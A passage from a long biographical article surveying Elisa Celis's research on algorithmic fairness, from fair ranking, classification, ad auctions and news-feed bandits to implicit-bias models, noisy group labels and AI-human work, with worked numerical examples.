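The limits reduce the value by 1.6% here. The last column is filled from the top down, with each place going to the highest-scoring remaining photograph that doesn't break a limit. Celis and her coauthors prove that this rule finds the best ranking if three conditions hold: each item has only one of the properties, there are only upper limits, and moving a better item above a worse one never reduces the total. For problems that also have lower limits, they give an exact but slower algorithm.

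Items with several properties are much harder to rank. If a photograph can count towards limits on gender, ethnicity and age at once, even deciding whether any ranking satisfies the upper limits is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm works in all cases. The team left open the case in which items have at most two properties.

They therefore settled for an approximation, using only upper limits and assuming that there are always plenty of items to fill the next place. Their algorithm considers every pairing of an item with a place, from the most valuable to the least, and accepts each one that doesn't conflict with earlier choices or break a limit. If items have at most Δ properties, each accepted pairing rules out at most Δ + 2 pairings from the best possible ranking, one for the same item, one for the same place, and one for each of the item's properties. None of these is worth more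 than the accepted pairing, so the total value is at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible, or one fifth when Δ = 3.

This process can leave some places empty. The algorithm fills them with a second set of items that satisfies the limits on its own, so the two sets together can contain at most twice the number a limit allows. If the limit is five men in the top ten, doubling it allows ten, and the limit has no effect. The authors acknowledge this problem but expect smaller violations in practice, because the bad cases require valuable items with many properties. The paper has no experiments to test this.

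### Classifiers and news feeds

A classifier makes yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. One standard of fairness, statistical parity, compares how often each group gets a yes. Another, predictive parity, compares how often each group's yes predictions turn out to be correct. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018; conference version 2019), Celis, Lingxiao Huang, Keswani and Vishnoi gave an algorithm that handles both and many other standards. They believed it was the first to handle predictive parity with a proven guarantee.

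Predictive parity is difficult because it involves a fraction, false alarms divided by all alarms, and changing the classifier changes both numbers. A fixed limit gets rid of the fraction. Requiring that at most 20% of a group's alarms be false is the same as requiring:

false alarms − 0.2 × all alarms ≤ 0

Users may only want the lowest group's rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's, without fixing a limit in advance. The algorithm then solves the problem for a series of fixed ranges. For example, if every group's rate is between 40% and 50%, the lowest is at least 80% of the highest.

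Celis and colleagues tested the algorithm on data about income, credit and reoffending, and reported near-perfect fairness on various measures, often with little loss of accuracy. But other researchers, including Chouldechova and Kleinberg, had shown that predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates, so users still have to choose between standards of fairness.

Celis and Vishnoi also applied limits to news feeds, beginning with *Fair Personalization* (2017). A site can use a bandit algorithm to learn what each reader clicks on, but the algorithm tends to end up showing only the kind of article that gets the most clicks. *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (2018), written with Sayash Kapoor and Farnood Salehi, limits the probability of showing each kind of article.

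For example, the limits might cap Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning articles at 75% of a feed each. Suppose a reader clicks on 60% of the Republican-leaning articles and 20% of the Democratic-leaning ones. A feed of only Republican-leaning articles would get 60 clicks per 100 articles, while the best feed within the limits would get 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. The site can still choose freely among the articles of each kind.

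The faster of the paper's two algorithms adapts ε-greedy, which Celis had earlier tested on crowdsourcing platforms, to choose only among allowed mixes of articles. This keeps the feed within the limits even while the algorithm is learning. The algorithm's expected regret, measured against the best allowed mix, grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

In simulations, meeting the 80% rule, a common legal test for discrimination, cost less than 5% of revenue. The team also measured how much the chance of seeing a given kind of content differed between readers. Keeping this difference below 60 percentage points cost about 8% of revenue. These figures don't show whether mixed feeds make readers less polarized. The team's 2019 version, *Controlling Polarization in Personalization*, won the best technical paper award at that year's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.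 Kapoor, Keswani, Vishnoi and Celis also built a prototype that shows an ordinary personalized feed and a balanced one. They described it in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (2018).

### Elections and the choice of limits

In *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (2018), Celis, Huang and Vishnoi extended the approach to elections with several winners. The limits apply to the make-up of the elected committee. Suppose three men lead an election for three seats with 90, 80 and 70 votes, and the leading woman has 60. If the committee must include at least one woman, she replaces the man with 70 votes, and the committee's total falls by 10 votes.

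In 2022, Celis published *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections*, a case study of an election in the Swiss canton of Valais. She wrote it with Florian Evéquoz, Johan Rochel and Keswani, but without Vishnoi.

One objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the groups and the limits. Celis and Vishnoi answer that fairness means different things in different settings, so their algorithms let the user set the limits. In the Adult dataset, for instance, a user who wants a sample to reflect the data would ask for 32% women, while one who wants to counter historical bias might ask for 50%.

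This answer makes the algorithms flexible, but it leaves the hardest decision, choosing the limits, to the user. The proofs cover how well an algorithm meets the limits, and they would also hold for limits that kept a disadvantaged group out. Zehlike and colleagues argue that "fairness is never purely technical", because it always depends on a set of values and a social context.

Limits also affect individual items, since two with the same value can have different chances of a high place because of their groups. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi accept this for web pages but say that ranking people may need more thought. In *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, Cai (2026) points to a legal risk for organizations that apply limits after scoring people, because they may in effect use different criteria for different groups.

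Cai instead changes the scoring formula and applies the same one to everyone. In his example, a college selects 500 applicants by weighting grades and test scores equally. It wants at least 40% to be women and 10% to be Black, but gets only 30% and 6%. Weighting grades at 60% and test scores at 40% meets both targets. Suitable weights don't always exist, and Cai proves that finding them is NP-hard when there are many groups, even with only two scores per person. His method is efficient when there are few places and few groups. It solves a different problem from the 2017 ranking algorithm, so it doesn't improve that algorithm's guarantee. The clearest later improvement from this period is the team's own 2018 sampling method, which gave up exact probabilities for speed.

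## Research and public work at Yale, since 2019

Celis and Vishnoi had both moved from EPFL to Yale by the time they published *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) with Anay Mehrotra, and they still listed Yale as their affiliation in their 2025 papers. The A+ Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for inclusive algorithms, names them as co-founders of Yale's Computation and Society Initiative. Celis also received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, and was a programme chair of the 2020 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

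### Fair ad auctions

An employer can advertise a job to everyone and still reach fewer women than men. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found this in 2018 with an ad for careers in science and technology. Facebook showed it to 20% more men than women, although 52% of its users were women.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi explain how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a clothing company advertises only to women, while an employer advertises to everyone. Each has $30, bids $1 for every viewer it wants, and pays $1 each time its ad is shown. Men and women visit the site in turn. The employer wins all the men, because nobody else bids for them. It ties with the clothing company for every woman, so it wins only half of them. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, the employer has reached 20 men and 10 women and has no money left.

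The employer could run separate campaigns for men and women, but platforms often reject such campaigns because they look discriminatory. The team instead puts fairness constraints on each advertiser's audience. Let q₁ be the chance that the next visitor is a woman who sees the employer's ad, and q₂ the chance that the visitor is a man who sees it. The platform then requires:

lower limit ≤ q₁ / (q₁ + q₂) ≤ upper limit

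The platform can set a limit for the employer and leave the clothing company free to target women. The employer can still bid more for women who are looking for work than for other women.

Celis and colleagues prove that the best rule with these limits is nearly the same as Myerson's. It adds a fixed shift to each advertiser's virtual value and gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest total. The shift depends on the advertiser and on the viewer's group. If the employer's ad is reaching too few women, each woman who sees it helps to meet the limit, so showing it to her is worth more to the platform than the virtual value alone. The shift adds this extra worth, and Myerson's theory then applies as before. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so honest bidding remains the best strategy, as in a second-price auction. The published rule always shows an ad, whereas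 Myerson's leaves a slot empty if every virtual value is negative. Strictly speaking, the published rule is therefore optimal only if the highest shifted value is never negative.

Small shifts can cost the platform little revenue, because they change the winner only when two ads are nearly tied. Suppose two advertisers compete for the women on a site, and their virtual values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. By the paper's formulas, each wins half the women without a shift, and the platform earns 1.5 per slot. A shift of 0.22 raises one advertiser's share to 60% and lowers revenue by 0.7%. A shift of 0.69 raises the share to 75% and lowers revenue by 5.1%.

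Finding the right shifts is harder because revenue can rise and fall unevenly as the shifts change, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill may stop at a false peak. The team searches over audiences instead. If a platform flips a coin between two auction rules, it gets the average of their audiences and of their revenues. The best rule for that average audience must earn at least as much, so revenue has no false peaks when plotted against audiences. At each step, the algorithm picks a slightly better audience and works out the shifts that produce it. The bound on its running time grows with at least the seventh power of the number of advertisers, so doubling their number multiplies the bound by 128 or more.

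The team ran a test on about 20 million bids that advertisers placed on Yahoo! search keywords in 2002 and 2003. The data has no information about users, so the team used pairs of keywords with advertisers in common to represent pairs of social groups. The team chose the 3,282 pairs with the least balanced results and required every advertiser to win both keywords equally often. Revenue fell by less than 5%, and the number of slots each advertiser won hardly changed.

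The cost is low partly because a tiny difference in bids can produce a very unbalanced audience. If one advertiser bids 1.01 for men and 0.99 for women, and its rival bids 1 for everyone, the first reaches only men and the second only women. Balancing their audiences costs the platform no more than 1% of its revenue. Limits would cost more where advertisers value one group much more than another, and it isn't possible to tell from keyword bids how often that happens with men and women. The theory also requires virtual values to rise with bids, but they did not in the Microsoft data that Celis had used for BIN-TAC.

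The team lists several other limitations. The model does not account for campaigns starting and stopping at different times. Combining attributes such as gender, race and age can produce a huge number of groups, each with its own limit. An advertiser could also meet its limits with an ad designed to put women off. The team did not study how much value advertisers lose.

### What platforms have done since

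Meta, which owns Facebook, changed how it delivers ads as part of a June 2022 settlement with the US government over housing ads. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and built a Variance Reduction System. Court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to an earlier Justice Department announcement.

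VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. If men make up 50% of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads they usually see, but get 40% of an ad's showings, the variance is 10%. VRS then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to close the gap. These adjustments resemble the shifts in the 2019 paper, but VRS multiplies bids instead of adding to virtual values, and a machine-learning model chooses the direction of each change. For housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep the variance below 10% for gender in 91.7% of ads and for race in 81%.

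*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 pairs of identical ads, one in each pair with VRS and one without. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, VRS reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%. This result is partly circular because the researchers had to estimate Meta's target from the VRS ads. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on that estimate. With VRS, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad with VRS.

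The settlement also counts showings instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. The limits in the 2019 paper have the same flaw, and an advertiser could also satisfy them by reaching fewer men without reaching more women. Imana and colleagues got better results than VRS by splitting an ad's budget between groups, which increased exposure for every group and cost advertisers less.

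Job ads, the subject of Celis's example, get weaker protection than housing ads. Meta applies VRS to them voluntarily and has no legal targets to meet. When Imana and colleagues labelled their hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its showings went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without VRS.

In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's job-ad algorithm discriminated by sex, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The campaign group Global Witness had placed real job ads with neutral wording and pictures, and Facebook showed jobs for mechanics mostly to men and jobs for teachers mostly to women. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction. France's equality watchdog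 also ruled against the company in late 2025 and gave it three months to fix the problem.

### Implicit bias and the Rooney Rule

The ad limits correct a side effect of competition between advertisers, but limits can also correct mistakes by the people making a selection. The best-known example is the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2003. It requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head-coaching job.

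In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled how such a rule could improve hiring. Each candidate has a latent utility, which is her true worth to the selector, and an observed utility, which is the selector's estimate of it. The selector estimates one group's utility accurately but divides the other group's by a factor greater than 1.

Suppose a panel has to shortlist two of four candidates. The two men have latent utilities of 10 and 7, and the two women have 9 and 6. The panel divides the women's scores by 1.5, so it sees them as 6 and 4 and picks both men, for a total latent utility of 17. If it must include at least one woman, it picks the man with 10 and the woman with 9, for a total of 19. This works even if the panel doesn't know it is biased, as long as it ranks the women correctly among themselves. If the women's latent utilities were actually 6 and 4, the same rule would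 lower the total from 17 to 16.

In *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020), Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi extended this model from shortlists to full rankings, with limits on the top k places like those in the 2017 ranking paper. They proved that some set of limits always restores the best ranking, and that under certain assumptions about how talent is distributed, simple Rooney Rule-style limits recover almost all the utility lost to bias. The second result depends on the two groups being equally talented, which no one can confirm from observed scores if those scores are biased.

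*The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2021), which the same three wrote with Chris Hays, studies panels that select candidates repeatedly. In its model, a panel becomes less biased as it sees good candidates from the group it underrates. Without the rule, the panel rarely picks anyone from that group, so its bias falls more slowly the more candidates there are. With the rule, the speed depends only on the size of the shortlist. In an experiment the team ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people subject to the rule went on to choose more minority candidates than it required.

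### When group data are wrong or missing

Fairness constraints on groups depend on accurate data about who belongs to them. People misreport their race or gender, clerks make mistakes, and some organizations never collect the information. US lenders, for instance, may not use it directly for loans other than mortgages. In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2021), Celis, Huang and colleagues showed how to train a fair classifier when some group labels are wrong.

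Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 20% of each group's labels are wrong. It approves 500 of the people recorded as group A and 400 of those recorded as group B. The ratio is 0.8, so it seems to pass the 80% rule. But each recorded group is a mixture of 800 people who belong there and 200 who don't. If a and b are the true numbers of approvals:

0.8a + 0.2b = 500

0.2a + 0.8b = 400

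This gives about 533 approvals for group A and 367 for group B, a ratio of only 0.69. Celis and colleagues build this correction into the limits on the classifier. They prove that the resulting classifier is very likely to be nearly as accurate and nearly as fair as the best fair classifier trained on perfect labels.

The correction also magnifies random errors in the recorded figures, by up to 1.7 times when 20% of labels are wrong and up to 5 times when 40% are wrong. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the equations have no unique solution.

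The team tested the method on the Adult dataset and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. In most cases it was fairer than an unconstrained classifier and lost little accuracy. But the researchers had added the label errors themselves, at random and at known rates, and real errors may follow a pattern. For example, one common method, which Meta uses for VRS, is to guess race from surname and neighbourhood. If those guesses are wrong more often in mixed neighbourhoods, and the classifier also uses neighbourhood, the simple equations no longer hold.

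The method is therefore a good answer to the objection that group data contain mistakes, provided someone can measure the error rates. It only partly answers the legal objection. The finished classifier doesn't use anyone's group to make a decision, but training it still requires group labels, and whether an organization may set limits by group at all is a legal question.

### AI and people at work

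In *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025), Celis, Huang and Vishnoi ask when AI replaces a worker and when it helps one. They describe a job as a set of tasks that need certain skills, and split each skill into a decision part and an action part. In programming, for example, working out how to solve a problem is a decision, and writing the code is an action. A human or AI worker's average ability in each part falls as the work gets harder, and random noise makes performance vary. The job succeeds if the combined error stays below a threshold.

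One result is that a small improvement in ability can turn likely failure into likely success. Suppose a job requires 50 skills and the average error must not exceed 25%. A worker has an action ability of 75%, and her performance on each part varies as widely as the model allows. Raising her decision ability from 71% to 79% raises her chance of success from about 10% to about 93%. With so many skills, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the result depends on which side of the threshold her average falls. The jump is less sharp if her errors tend to occur together, for instance on a bad day.

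Combining workers can have the same effect. Suppose a person has abilities of 85% for decisions and 65% for actions, and an AI system has the reverse. Each has an average error of 25%, so if the threshold is 20%, each almost always fails. If the person makes the decisions and the AI carries them out, the error falls to 15% and the pair almost always succeeds. This calculation ignores any losses from handing over the work.

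The model also offers an explanation for Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that AI help benefited less skilled customer-service agents most. If two agents make equally good decisions but one is worse at carrying them out, an AI that takes over the execution helps that agent more and closes the gap, though it does not remove differences in how well agents make decisions.

Celis and colleagues applied the model to job descriptions from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and to AI scores from BIG-bench Lite, a set of 24 tests from 2022. They concluded that AI complements human skills rather than replacing them. This conclusion depends on the scores, because the same formulas favour giving an AI system the whole job if it is better than a person at both parts.

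### When people expect less from success

The research on implicit bias looks at selectors who misjudge people. In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), including Milind Sohoni of IIT Bombay, instead assume that selectors judge everyone correctly but one group expects to gain less from being selected. For example, women in the United States earned 83.1% of what men earned in 2021, so a woman might reasonably expect less from a degree. The researchers add that AI tools may make this worse, because language models have given different salary advice to people with the same qualifications but different backgrounds.

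In the model, candidates compete for a limited number of places by putting in effort, and those with the highest scores win. A winner gains the value she puts on a place, but every candidate expends effort whether or not she wins. These values range from 0 to 1 in the advantaged group and from 0 to ρ in the disadvantaged group, where ρ is less than 1.

With very many candidates, the score needed to win becomes predictable. Nobody gains by working to exceed it, and anyone who values a place at less than the effort it takes doesn't try. The places therefore go to the people who value them most. The table shows the result for two groups of equal size and equal initial ability, with ρ = 0.8.

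| Places per 100 candidates | Effort needed | Advantaged group selected | Disadvantaged group selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 | 56% | 44% | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 38% | 22% | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 29% | 11% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 20% | 0% | 0 |

The same 20% gap in expectations does far more damage when places are scarce. With 10 places per 100 candidates, nobody in the disadvantaged group values a place enough to compete for it.

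Celis and colleagues work out whether adding places or narrowing the gap in expectations is cheaper for an institution that has to meet a target such as the 80% rule. An institution with 20 places per 100 candidates could meet that rule by expanding to 50 places, or by keeping its 20 places and raising ρ from 0.8 to about 0.95, for example by improving pay for the disadvantaged group's graduates.

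The case for the Rooney Rule doesn't apply to this model. Under the Rooney Rule, a limit raises quality because the panel's scores are wrong, but in this model the scores are right and the people who miss out have put in less effort. A limit might still change how hard people try, since each group would then compete partly for its own places.

The model relies on the strong assumption that candidates know how much both groups value a place and work out their best effort from that. It also covers only one round of selection. In practice, a group that wins few places may come to expect even less, which would widen the gap over time.

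### Teaching and public positions

Celis's undergraduate course at Yale is called "Data Science Ethics". She told Shelton that it began with a week on how to think about ethical decisions. Students then looked at each stage of work with data, from collection to the effects of biased algorithms on people. She has also spoken at TEDxProvidence and co-wrote *More Competitive Search Through Regulation*, a policy paper on the search engine market. She does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or catastrophic risk.
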